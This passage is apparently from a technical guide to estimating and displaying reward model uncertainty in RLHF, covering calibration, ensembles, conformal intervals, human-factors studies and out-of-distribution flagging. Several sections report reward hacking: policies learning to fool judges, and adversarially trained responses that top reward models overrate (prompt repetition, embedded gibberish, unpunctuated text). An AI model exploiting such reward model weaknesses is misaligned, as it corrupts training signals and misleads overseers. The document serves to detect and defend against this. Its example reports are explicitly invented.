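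$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

With a variance of 1, the limit is 1.7 for the best of 4 responses and 2.6 for the best of 32. Before training a policy, a developer can use this kind of selection to approximate the effects of training with less compute. The developer samples 32 responses to each prompt, has people compare the top-scoring response with another response, and repeats the four measurements on those comparisons. This won't reproduce everything a policy can learn, but it tests the estimate on responses that the reward model is likely to overrate.

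Agnihotri and Kapoor tested calibration during actual policy training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on mathematics problems, using a judge from their company, FuturixAI, that gives the probability that an answer is correct. Before training, they calibrated the judge on 1,024 answers from four other models and then left it unchanged. They checked all 25,600 answers that the policy wrote over 100 training steps against the answer key.

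The judge's ECE on these answers was 0.074 and its Brier score was 0.077. A second judge used the same model but took its probabilities from the model's next-word predictions. On answers from the policy trained against this second judge, its ECE was 0.141 and its Brier score was 0.106. FuturixAI's judge underestimated the policy's accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points throughout the run, so there was no sign of the growing overestimate that overoptimization would produce.

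Results were worse when they trained a policy only on 1,758 hard problems, each solved by the original model in at most three of eight attempts. The judge gave answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were. ECE rose to 0.11. With a cutoff of 0.5, the judge accepted 65% of the correct answers and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones. Because most answers were wrong, these figures imply that about four in ten accepted answers were wrong.

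The accuracy of the judge's confident judgments also varied by subject. On a fixed set of answers from other models, the answers it gave a probability above 0.9 before calibration were correct 87% of the time in mathematics but 74% in code. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a model that reads code without running it can't detect the unusual cases in which the code fails. An overseer would therefore need to know how accurate the judge's confident judgments are in each subject.

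This is useful evidence that calibration can persist through some policy training, but the judge is not an ensemble, a Bayesian layer or a conformal method. The policy also trained for at most 100 steps on problems with known answers, so results could differ in longer runs on open-ended tasks.

*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) measured the coverage of conformal intervals during training on a toy task. GPT-2-small, a language model from 2019, learned to pick from a list of candidates with known true rewards. At each step, the researchers reweighted the calibration cases to resemble the policy's current responses. With a 90% target, average coverage over the run was between 92.6% and 94.4% across eight ways of training the policy. The intervals were wide, spanning 36% to 43% of the reward scale on average.

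Prinster and colleagues note that such corrections are hard to apply because they require comparing probability distributions over complex data. Lee and colleagues make this easier by reducing each response to a few features that a judge assesses. Their correction assumes that responses with the same features have about the same true rewards before and after the policy changes. A policy that learns to fool the judge breaks that assumption. Coverage averaged over a whole run could also hide a drop near the end, when overoptimization is most likely.

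Evidence on ensembles is less encouraging. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a policy on school mathematics problems against several evaluators at once. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising, because the policy learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly even though the solutions were wrong. An overseer who treated agreement among the evaluators as a sign of safety would have trusted many of these wrong solutions.

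None of these experiments compares the three methods on responses from the same trained policy. A team that plans to rely on an estimate during training has to make that comparison itself, by labeling responses from several checkpoints and computing each method's confident error rate at each checkpoint.

### Choosing a method

A developer who receives only scores from someone else's reward model can't build a Bayesian layer, but can calibrate conformal intervals or collect scores from several providers' models. For a developer who has the embeddings and the training comparisons, a Bayesian linear head on a model already tuned for reward modeling is a sensible first choice. It did well in *RewardUQ* and adds little computation. With 4,096 features, the uncertainty calculation takes about 17 million multiplications, while a model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion for every token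 it processes. An ensemble makes more sense when the developer can get models with different pretraining.

A developer can also combine the methods by using the spread from an ensemble or a Bayesian layer to set the widths of conformal intervals. In the table, "labels needed" excludes the few hundred labeled comparisons needed to test any of the methods.

| | Ensemble | Bayesian output layer | Conformal prediction |
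|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Several reward models, or the means to train them | Embeddings and the training comparisons | Scores or preference probabilities only |
| Labels needed | None beyond the training data | None beyond the training data | At least 9 for a 90% target, and in practice hundreds, with new ones as the policy changes |
| Cost per response | One full pass per member, or one pass plus small heads | One pass plus a small matrix calculation | One pass plus a lookup, if the score is the only input |
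| What is guaranteed | Nothing about the error rate | Nothing about the error rate unless the model's assumptions hold | Average coverage of judges' labels, for cases like the calibration set |
| Typical failure | All members share an error and agree on it | The embedding leaves out the defect, so the spread stays small | Coverage falls as the policy changes, or the intervals are too wide to settle anything |

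## Choosing a form that people read correctly

An overseer can misread an uncertainty estimate even if it passes every statistical test. Developers can display the estimate in several forms, each of which omits some information.

### One case in six forms

Suppose an ensemble gives response A a score of 3.1 ± 0.8 and response B a score of 2.0 ± 0.9, where ± marks one standard deviation. The gap is 1.1, which the Bradley-Terry model converts to a preference probability of $1/(1+e^{-1.1})$, or 75%.

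| Form | What the overseer sees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Score with error bar | A: 3.1 ± 0.8; B: 2.0 ± 0.9 | Whether the two errors move together |
| Preference probability with a range | 75% prefer A (35% to 94%) | Whether more data would narrow the range |
| Prediction set | {A} or {A, B}, depending on the cutoff | How much likelier A is than B |
| Frequency | People choose A in about 75 of 100 comparisons like this one | How precisely anyone knows the 75 |
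| Words | "Probably A" | The number |
| Recommended action | "Accept A" or "Check this pair" | The costs behind the advice |

The range of 35% to 94% comes from combining the extremes of the two error bars. A's lowest score (2.3) minus B's highest (2.9) gives a gap of −0.6, and A's highest (3.9) minus B's lowest (1.1) gives 2.8. This would be right only if the reward model always overrated B when it underrated A. Usually an ensemble's errors on two responses to the same prompt move together, and the range narrows as their correlation rises. These ranges extend one standard deviation either side of the gap:

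| Correlation | Standard deviation of the gap | Range of the preference probability |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.70 | 35% to 94% |
| 0 | 1.20 | 47% to 91% |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 67% to 82% |

Readers can make the same mistake with error bars. If the errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the chance that the ranking is wrong is about one in 400, but the bars overlap between 2.3 and 2.9, which makes B look as if it could easily be the better response. Even if the ranking is right, one judge in four would choose B. The error bars show uncertainty about the scores, and the 75% is the share of judges who would choose A. An overseer who confuses the two may distrust a sound ranking or think that judges agree when they are split three to one.

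The other forms can also mislead. The contents of a prediction set depend on the cutoff. Here, including every response with a probability of at least 0.30 gives {A}, but lowering the cutoff to 0.20 gives {A, B}. Rewording the model's 0.75 as "75 in 100" implies a track record, so it is misleading unless the developer has counted how often such predictions are right. One rater may take "probably" to mean 60% and another 90%. A recommended action is the easiest to follow, but it is right only under the developer's assumptions about how bad each outcome would be.

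### A trial of sets that vary in size

Prediction sets have the most careful test on people. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a preregistered randomized trial with 450 paid participants, none of whom needed specialist knowledge. Each person did one of three tasks:

- naming the object in a photograph that appeared for 0.22 seconds (20 options, 100 photographs)
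- picking the emotion in a Reddit comment (10 options, 50 comments)
- classifying a highlighted name in a Wikipedia sentence (20 options, 50 sentences)

In each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set whose size varied with the model's uncertainty. The researchers gave both kinds of set about the same coverage, so any advantage of the conformal sets had to come from their smaller average size or from the information in their varying size. Everyone practiced on 20 examples and saw the correct answer after each response.

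The table gives the differences in accuracy as effect sizes, meaning the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among participants.

| | Photographs | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy alone | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Coverage of the conformal sets | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average size of the conformal sets | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Three answers against no help | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
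| Conformal sets against no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Conformal sets against three answers | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Conformal sets improved accuracy on all three tasks compared with either alternative. When classifying emotions, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three answers. Conformal sets made people significantly faster only at classifying names, and people without help were fastest at classifying emotions.

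The gain was largest when the set contained a single answer. In a follow-up with new participants, Cresswell and colleagues used a less efficient procedure that raised the average set size on emotions from 2.49 to 2.77, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about as well as before on sets of any given size, but fewer sets had just one answer. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the model giving people a single answer when it is confident. On emotions and names, the model's top answer was right more often than the people who had its help, so the trial shows that sets help people, but not that people should make the final choice. On objects that the model recognized poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people tended to be less accurate with sets than without them.

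Little of this result carries over to a choice between two responses. A set of three names rules out 17 of 20 options, but with only two options, a set either names one response or includes both and rules out nothing. That is less informative than a probability such as 75%. The trial can't show that sets work better than probabilities, because no participant saw probabilities. Participants also learned the right answer every time, which raters of open-ended responses rarely do. The result is more relevant to a reviewer picking the best of 16 responses, because a set that narrowed them to three could save a lot of reading.

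The wording on the screen would also mislead raters. Participants saw sentences such as "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by the set, but 92% was the average over all cases. In the HelpSteer2 test, sets with one response were wrong about a third of the time, although coverage was 89% overall. A rater who saw "There is an 89% probability that people prefer A" would therefore meet about three times as many errors as the sentence implied.

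### Whether to show a probability or a set

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that coverage guarantees fit human decisions poorly. Someone who has only a calibrated probability can use it to choose the action with the best average result. A prediction set doesn't indicate which of its members are more credible, so there is no single best way to use it.

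Suppose a reviewer can accept A, accept B, or send the pair to a specialist who always gets it right. A correct verdict is worth 10 points and a wrong one 0, but using the specialist deducts 4 points, leaving 6. A reviewer who sees a preference probability of 75% for A should accept A, which is worth 7.5 points on average. If the reviewer sees only the set {A, B}, the choice depends on habits that Hullman and colleagues catalog. Some people use a set to check an answer they already have in mind, so a reviewer who leaned toward B would find it in the set and keep it. Others treat the members as equally likely, so they would value accepting either response at 5 points and call the specialist instead.

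Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, prove that sets are the right form for a different kind of decision maker, one who wants a floor under the result. For each case $X$, this person wants an action $a$ and a guaranteed value $\nu$ such that

$$P\big(u(a(X),Y) \ge \nu(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $u$ is the value of the action once the true answer $Y$ is known, and wants the floor to be as high as possible on average. The proof has two parts. Given only a set $C$ with a coverage guarantee, the best policy is to pick the action whose worst result within the set is best:

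$$a^*(C) = \arg\max_a \min_{y \in C} u(a,y)$$

If the developer designs the sets well, no policy can achieve a higher floor than this rule, so this decision maker loses nothing by seeing a set instead of the full probabilities. In the example, the reviewer accepts A when the set is {A}. When the set is {A, B}, accepting either response could be worth 0, while sending the pair to the specialist is always worth 6. The reviewer therefore sends it to the specialist, even though accepting A has a higher average value.

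The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Kiyani and colleagues agree that calibrated probabilities suit people who care about averages, and Hullman and colleagues accept that sets can suit cautious decisions such as medical ones. The right form therefore depends on the kind of decision an overseer is making. A rater who judges hundreds of ordinary pairs a day should care about the average and would do better with a probability. A reviewer of medical answers may reasonably prefer a set, to limit how bad the outcome can be.

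That floor is also an average over cases, so it guarantees less than it seems to. The specialist's cases never fail, so all the failures would be verdicts that the reviewer accepted. With sets like those in the HelpSteer2 test, about a third of the accepted verdicts would be wrong.

The rule also needs a value for every outcome. Kiyani and colleagues show that the best sets depend on those values and don't generally come from a simple cutoff on a score. A developer who has the values can apply the rule and show the reviewer the resulting action, so there is little reason to display the set.

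Hullman and colleagues raise a further problem that affects probabilities too. Overseers often have information that the model lacks. If the reviewer notices that A recommends a dangerous dose, the 75% no longer applies, because it describes pairs that the reward model treats as similar, and the model's score may not reflect the dose. A display can help by naming what the reward model doesn't account for.

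### Whether decisions follow the numbers

The theory assumes that people take a probability at face value. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments. In one, 150 people saw a predicted chance of rain and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, another 175 people saw a borrower's predicted chance of repaying a loan and said how likely they were to approve it. Each person judged 20 cases and saw the outcome after each one.

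Different groups saw probabilities from different versions of the model. Calibration reduced the model's expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but it barely changed how closely people's decisions followed the predictions.

What did change their decisions was a correction based on prospect theory, an account of choice under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In this theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. A standard formula for the perceived probability is

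$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

Nizri and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.71$, a value from an earlier survey of Americans. With this value, a displayed 87% feels like 75%, so they inverted the formula and showed people more extreme numbers. People's decisions followed the predictions most closely when the predictions were both calibrated and corrected, although for loans the advantage over correcting the uncalibrated model was not significant.

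Reward model developers should be slow to copy this. People can follow a prediction more closely without making better decisions, and the main results don't compare how many bad loans each group approved. A reviewer who kept records would also find that responses marked 87% were right only 75% of the time, and a training lead who used the 87% in a cost calculation would get the wrong answer. Calibration still matters, because if people respond much the same way whether or not a number is calibrated, they will also act on a wrong number.

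Participants' stated trust didn't differ significantly between the versions, except for one with random outcomes. Asking overseers whether they trust a display is therefore a poor way to find out whether it changes what they do.

Experts can also agree with wrong predictions even when they see an uncertainty score. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026), five medical experts looked at nine images of blood cells, each with a model's classification and an uncertainty score. Six of the classifications were wrong, and the experts agreed with these in 12 of 30 responses.

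Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone don't prevent over-reliance. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they deliberately gave the experts three wrong classifications with low uncertainty scores. Half of the 30 responses were therefore to confident errors, where the low score wrongly suggested that the classification was reliable. No group worked without scores, so the study can't show whether the scores reduced or increased mistakes. With only 30 responses, the 95% confidence interval for the 40% figure runs from about 25% to 58%, even ignoring that the responses came from just five people.

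The experts then saw which parts of the image contributed most to the uncertainty. This generally raised their confidence in correct classifications and lowered it in wrong ones with high uncertainty scores. But for wrong classifications with low uncertainty scores, experts became more confident in the wrong answer in 4 of 15 responses, because the explanation matched their own doubts about the image. Explaining an uncertainty estimate can therefore make people trust it more, even though the estimate is no more accurate.

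A larger experiment, reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), found no such effect from explanations. About 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI system, and explaining its uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the system. They were more confident when the system was more certain, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

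### Words, highlights and extra scores

Verbal hedges can work very well if they appear on the right cases. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI system picks and places one. Participants decided whether to accept each move. The AI system picked the right piece only about 36% of the time.

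| What participants saw | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system's original message | 78% | 79% |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| Description, with hedges where the model was uncertain | 50% | 60% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

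The hedges in the third row required the researchers to know which moves were wrong, so no developer could deploy them. The fourth row shows a realistic version, with the same wording but with hedges placed according to the model's own uncertainty. With these hedges, people were much worse at telling good moves from bad ones than with those in the third row, and no better than people who had only the description.

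The cause was the model's uncertainty estimate, which barely distinguished wrong moves from correct ones. Of the moves it flagged, 69% were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. When a correct move had a hedge, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. When a wrong move had no hedge, acceptance was 62%, compared with 56% among people who never saw hedges. That last difference may be due to chance, but it is consistent with people reading the absence of a warning as reassurance. A reward model whose spread tracks error as weakly as the ensembles in Gleave and Irving's experiment could mislead its reviewers in the same way.

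The precise description helped more reliably than the realistic hedges. It gave people something to check against their own knowledge, whereas a hedge only told them to be careful. Poelitz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020). In that experiment, confidence scores changed which recommendations people accepted but didn't improve their decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI system. Telling a rater that the reward model is unsure about a pair is useful only if the rater can judge that pair better than the model can.

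A plain probability compares well with explanations. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people who saw the AI's predicted probability recovered from 37.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 16.2% for people who saw explanations written by a language model. The probability group also agreed with fewer of the AI's correct answers, 75.8% against 84.2%. Its overall accuracy was still the highest of the four groups with AI help, at 60.5%. The lowest of the four reached 53.5%, and people without help reached 24.6%. The paper presents these as descriptive figures, so the order of the four groups could be partly due to chance.

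Showing uncertainty in finer detail is not necessarily better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual tokens (words or parts of words) made people agree with the AI system more without making them better at finding its errors. A single uncertainty rating for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Marking uncertainty at an intermediate level, on the relations within an answer, led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. These results are a reason not to highlight doubtful phrases for people reviewing reward model verdicts, because reviewers may look at the highlights instead of checking the facts.

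Adding a second score doesn't teach people when to trust the first. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK a series of 15 skin images. Each image came with a melanoma score and a reliability score, which measured how similar the image was to the model's training data. The two scores could conflict. For example, one image had a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of 11. Participants' trust did not match the model's actual performance any better as they saw more images.

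This result is less surprising given that the participants never saw the true diagnoses. But reviewers of open-ended responses usually don't have a known correct answer to check against either. Of the introductions that Ventura and colleagues tried, only one reliably affected trust in individual predictions, and its effects were inconsistent. It disclosed the model's limitations by showing that slightly rotating or blurring an image could change the output a lot. Since everyone saw the reliability score, the experiment can't show whether people would have done worse without it.

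### Sample reports for a rater and a training lead

There appears to be no published study of how reviewers or training leads read a reward model's uncertainty. The closest study for raters is a Google DeepMind experiment that showed them a model's confidence, but it mainly concerns when raters defer to the model. None of the experiments described here compares error bars or frequencies with plain probabilities. The two reports below are therefore reasonable guesses, and their figures are invented. A team can test them by mixing in pairs with known answers and giving half of its overseers the old display. It should count both the wrong verdicts people accept and the correct ones they overturn, because the realistic hedges in the puzzle experiment led people to accept fewer wrong moves but also to reject more correct ones.

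The report for a rater covers the pair from the start of this section. The rater should see it only after making a first choice. Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they commit to an answer before seeing the advice. This matters here because a label that simply copies the reward model's choice would train the next reward model to make the same mistakes. The team should keep a record of the first choice even if the rater changes it.

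| Pair 4172 | |
|---|---|
| Reward model's choice | A |
| Track record | In 400 recent comparisons with a similar score gap, people agreed with the model 300 times. |
| Main reason for doubt | People disagree about pairs like this one. |
| Not checked | Whether the facts in either response are true |
| What to do | Check the factual claims, then keep or change your choice. |

The report leaves out the error bars because a rater can't do anything with them. It gives the 75% as a count, so the rater can see where the number comes from and that it describes a group of similar pairs. It also gives the reason for doubt, so the rater knows that a long search for the one right answer may be a waste of time.

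A training lead needs to know the state of the whole run. In this example, three raters judged each of 400 new comparisons at each checkpoint, and a reward model verdict counts as an error if at least two of them rejected it.

| | Before training | Step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward on the same prompts | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Confident verdicts | 252 of 400 | 280 of 400 |
| Errors among confident verdicts | 12 (4.8%; 95% interval 3% to 8%) | 42 (15%; 95% interval 11% to 20%) |
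| Doubtful verdicts, mainly from scarce data | 60 | 45 |
| Doubtful verdicts, mainly from disagreement among people | 88 | 75 |
| Where the confident errors are | No clear pattern | 30 of 42 favor an answer written as a list |
| Recommended action | Continue | Don't release this checkpoint. Buy labels that compare lists with ordinary prose. |

Without the row on errors, this run would look healthy, because the reward has risen and the reward model is confident about more of its verdicts. The fresh labels show that its confident verdicts are wrong about three times as often as before. The report also separates uncertainty due to scarce data from uncertainty due to disagreement among people, so the lead can see which doubtful comparisons are worth labeling further.

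## Flagging responses unlike the training data

The training lead in the last example found out about the list-heavy answers only because raters judged 400 fresh comparisons. Raters can't judge every response that a policy writes during training. A flag picks out responses that the reward model may be unable to judge because it has learned from nothing similar. A team can set up flagging in five steps:

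1. Choose a signal that rises on unfamiliar responses, such as the spread of an ensemble.
2. Compute the signal on held-out responses of a familiar kind, and set a threshold that few of them exceed.
3. Estimate how many flags this will raise, and compare the number with what reviewers can handle.
4. Have reviewers check flagged responses and a random sample of unflagged ones.
5. As the policy changes, label some of its new responses and set the threshold again.

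### Uncertainty on benchmark data

The distance-aware model that Xu and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 comparisons was more uncertain on RewardBench and RM-Bench than on HelpSteer2, and its accuracy fell as its uncertainty rose. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the pairs were harder. DeepSeek-R1, a separate model, took 540 seconds to process the 719 most uncertain RewardBench pairs and 361 seconds to process 719 random pairs, which suggests that the uncertain pairs were hard for other models too. Some flagged cases will therefore probably be similar to the training data but difficult.

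Benchmarks are also a weak stand-in for what a trained policy writes. Policy training searches for responses that the reward model overrates, but benchmark creators didn't select responses to exploit the particular model under test. Pan and colleagues illustrate this overrating with a request for a "brief and practical tip", where a short, useful answer scores 8.0 and a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20.0.

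In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) deliberately ran such a search by training a policy to write responses that a target reward model scored above average and a second reward model scored very low. All three targets were among the top performers on RewardBench, but one gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Human judges rated the adversarial responses worse than ordinary ones in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the target.

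Disagreement between reward models indicated low quality mainly on such extreme responses. In a simulation where a "gold" reward model defined quality, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on adversarial ones. The −0.70 figure makes the method look better than it is, because the search had selected responses on which the two models disagreed. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss bad responses that every reward model overrates.

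### Unfamiliar responses can be good, and familiar ones bad

A French summary can be good and still be unfamiliar to a reward model trained on English summaries. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) translated summaries into French, Spanish and German. The reward model's accuracy at picking the better summary fell from 72.3% to 65.7%. When they translated only the source text, accuracy fell less, to 70.3%. A flag on a French summary is therefore a warning about the score, not evidence about the summary's quality. Similarly, when Bukharin and colleagues deliberately trained a policy for too long, many of its responses were still good but had oddities such as excessive formatting.

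Responses that resemble the training data can also be bad. An answer claiming that antibiotics cure flu may match thousands of training examples in tone, length and structure. If the representation used to compare them doesn't capture the false claim, the comparison can't detect it.

Responses that differ slightly from the training data are a particular problem. LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced random words in summaries. With mild changes, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence. With severe changes, its confidence also fell and again matched its accuracy well. More severe changes were also easier to detect, so the responses on which the model was most overconfident were among the hardest to flag.

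### Distance in the reward model's representations

A more direct signal is the distance between a response's internal representation and those of familiar responses. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built a reward model that compresses each response into a short list of numbers before scoring it. For a chosen response $w$ and a rejected one $l$, training maximizes

$$\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) - \beta\,(\mathrm{KL}_w + \mathrm{KL}_l)$$

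The first term rewards correct predictions of preference. Each KL term measures how far the distribution of a response's compressed representation is from a fixed normal distribution. This penalizes the model for storing any detail of the response, so it should keep mainly the details that help predict preferences. The researchers found many outliers among these representations when a policy overoptimized.

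Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, turned this finding into a statistical test. They compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the representations of responses that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. For a new response with representation $s$, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)$$

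The distance $D$ gives more weight to shifts in directions where familiar responses vary little. If the representations of familiar responses follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, and the test flags any response whose distance is above the 99th percentile for familiar responses. When each representation has 128 numbers, $D^2$ averages 128 for familiar responses and the cutoff is 168.

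The researchers checked the pattern on four language models and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labeled responses as reward hacking if they were repetitive, overcautious or off topic, and these responses lay much farther from the mean than the others. Euclidean and cosine distance, which ignore the covariance, didn't clearly separate the two groups. The test also depends on the compression step, because outliers in a standard reward model's representations didn't reliably correspond to reward hacking. The labels covered only three fairly obvious faults, so the test might still miss a persuasive false claim.

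Teams shouldn't assume that the test will flag only 1% of familiar responses. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a framework for comparing detectors in reinforcement learning, lists sensitivity to the covariance estimate as a main limitation of Mahalanobis distance. If the true variance is 10% higher than the estimate in every direction, the test flags about 7% of familiar responses. Miao and colleagues filter out distant responses to make the data closer to normally distributed, which could cause the variance to be underestimated. Setting the cutoff from held-out familiar responses is safer.

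A developer who sees only scores has fewer options. LeVine and colleagues tested an energy score, which treats a pair as unfamiliar when both responses score low:

$$E = -\log\big(e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}\big)$$

At the threshold that caught 95% of pairs with translated summaries, it also flagged 71.5% of the English pairs. It is especially unsuitable for policy training, because overoptimized responses have high scores and would therefore appear to resemble the training data. The arbitrary constant in a prompt's scores also shifts $E$.

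Each signal can rise for reasons other than unfamiliarity, and each has blind spots:

| Signal | Can rise on familiar responses when | Can stay low on unfamiliar responses when |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble spread | A small ensemble gives a noisy estimate | All members extend the same wrong pattern |
| Bayesian distance | A known feature has an unusually large value | The embedding leaves out what is new |
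| Interval width | Raters disagree | The model wrongly predicts a narrow range of ratings |
| Representation distance | The covariance estimate is too small | The representation leaves out what is new |
| Energy score | Both responses score low | The policy has learned to earn high scores |

Among methods tested on responses from trained policies, representation distance has the most encouraging evidence, though only with a compressed representation. Miao and colleagues also used their reward model, which has such a representation, to monitor policies trained against other reward models. A team can therefore keep its existing reward model and train a second one with a compressed representation as a monitor.

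### Thresholds and review budgets

Suppose a policy writes 10,000 responses, of which 200 are unfamiliar. A detector with 80% sensitivity flags 160 of these. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it also flags 490 of the 9,800 familiar responses. Reviewers receive 650 flagged responses, of which only about a quarter are unfamiliar.

At five minutes each, the flags take 54 hours to review, and 41 of those hours go to false alarms. A reviewer who has just dismissed several false alarms will probably check the next flag less carefully, and may approve a response that the detector correctly flagged.

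When unfamiliar responses are rare, cutting false alarms helps more than catching every case:

| Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Flags | Correct flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 650 | 160 | 25% |
| 100% | 5% | 690 | 200 | 29% |
| 80% | 1% | 258 | 160 | 62% |
| 95% | 71.5% | 7,197 | 190 | 2.6% |

The last row uses the energy score's results on translated summaries. Picking responses at random would do almost as well, because 2% of them are unfamiliar.

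The cutoff controls the false alarm rate. With 1,000 held-out familiar responses, a cutoff at the 50th-highest value gives a rate of about 5%, and one at the 10th-highest gives about 1%. A stricter cutoff usually lowers sensitivity too, so matching the third row of the table generally requires a better detector. Small changes in the cutoff can greatly change the workload. Of RM-Bench's 11,943 pairs, Xu and colleagues' model put 242 above a cutoff of 1.45, 1,285 above 1.40 and 3,188 above 1.35.

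If there are still too many flags, reviewers can start with the responses with the highest rewards, because training will reinforce those most. When collecting adversarial examples, Bukharin and colleagues kept a response only if its reward was above average for the prompt and its uncertainty was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean for ordinary responses.

Reviewers who see only flagged responses can't learn what the detector misses. In the first row of the table, 40 unfamiliar responses remain among the 9,350 unflagged ones. A random sample of 300 unflagged responses would contain one or two of them on average, and more than a quarter of such samples would contain none. The sample is more useful for finding errors on familiar responses. If the reward model misjudges 10% of unflagged responses, the sample should contain about 30 errors. If the error rate among flagged responses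 is no higher, the flags aren't helping reviewers find mistakes.

### Monitoring for drift

The training lead can also use the number of flags to judge how far the policy has moved. If the number of unfamiliar responses rises from 200 to 2,000 in 10,000, the same detector raises 2,000 flags, of which 1,600 are correct. A team that always reviews the 300 most unusual responses would see no change in its workload. The lead should therefore count every response above a fixed threshold, even if reviewers read only some of them.

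In Miao and colleagues' experiments, the share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and then rose sharply under a standard reward model. They used the rise to decide when to stop training one 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 rated the resulting responses better than those produced by training with the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy.

Flags on single responses can miss drift. When the policy in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment began to write far more lists, no single list would have looked unusual. But in a sample of 400 answers, the original rate of 8% would give about 32 lists, and 48 would be nearly three standard errors above that. A team should therefore track simple features such as length, lists and refusals across whole batches.

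Recalculating the threshold from the policy's latest responses can hide drift, because whatever the policy now writes then counts as normal. Before resetting the threshold, the team should have people label some of the new responses and retrain the reward model on them. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain cases to human annotators for this purpose. The team can then set a new review threshold on held-out responses of the same kind, while keeping the original threshold for the drift count.

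### What to show with a flag

A reviewer can't do much with a raw score like "distance 13.4", and the similarity score in Ventura and colleagues' skin-image experiment didn't make people's trust match the model's performance. Showing the nearest training examples, and how people judged them, lets the reviewer compare them with the flagged response. LeVine and colleagues note that developers don't always release a reward model's training data. When they don't, a team can use its own labeled comparisons.

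This invented flag uses one of the weaknesses that Bukharin and colleagues found:

| Response 2207 | |
|---|---|
| Reason for the flag | Farther from familiar responses than 996 of 1,000 held-out ones, with a reward in the top 5% |
| Nearest labeled examples | Three answers to similar questions, with the choices people made |
| Possible difference | This response repeats the question four times. None of the examples does. |
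| What to do | Decide whether it answers the question. Unusual wording alone is not a fault. |

A language model could draft the "possible difference" row for the reviewer to check. The team should also use an ordinary text search to choose some of the examples by topic. The reward model's own nearest matches for the antibiotics answer might be accurate medical answers in the same style, which could make the false claim look more trustworthy.

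## Deferring uncertain judgments to a person or a stronger model

Deferral means passing a case to a person or a stronger model instead of accepting the reward model's judgment. Like flagging a response, it helps only if the reviewer can judge the case better than the reward model did. Reviews cost far more than reward scores, so a team needs a rule for deciding which cases to defer.

### When deferring pays

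For a given case, let $a_M$ be the chance that the reward model is right and $a_R$ the chance that the reviewer would be right. Let $C_E$ be the cost of a wrong verdict and $C_R$ the cost of a review. Accepting the reward model's verdict costs $(1-a_M)C_E$ on average, and deferring costs $(1-a_R)C_E + C_R$. Deferring is therefore cheaper when

$$(a_R - a_M)\,C_E > C_R$$

If a wrong verdict costs $50 and a review costs $5, deferring saves money on average when the reviewer's chance of being right on that case is more than 10 percentage points higher than the reward model's. If the reviewer is always right, this means deferring whenever the reward model's chance of being right is below 90%.

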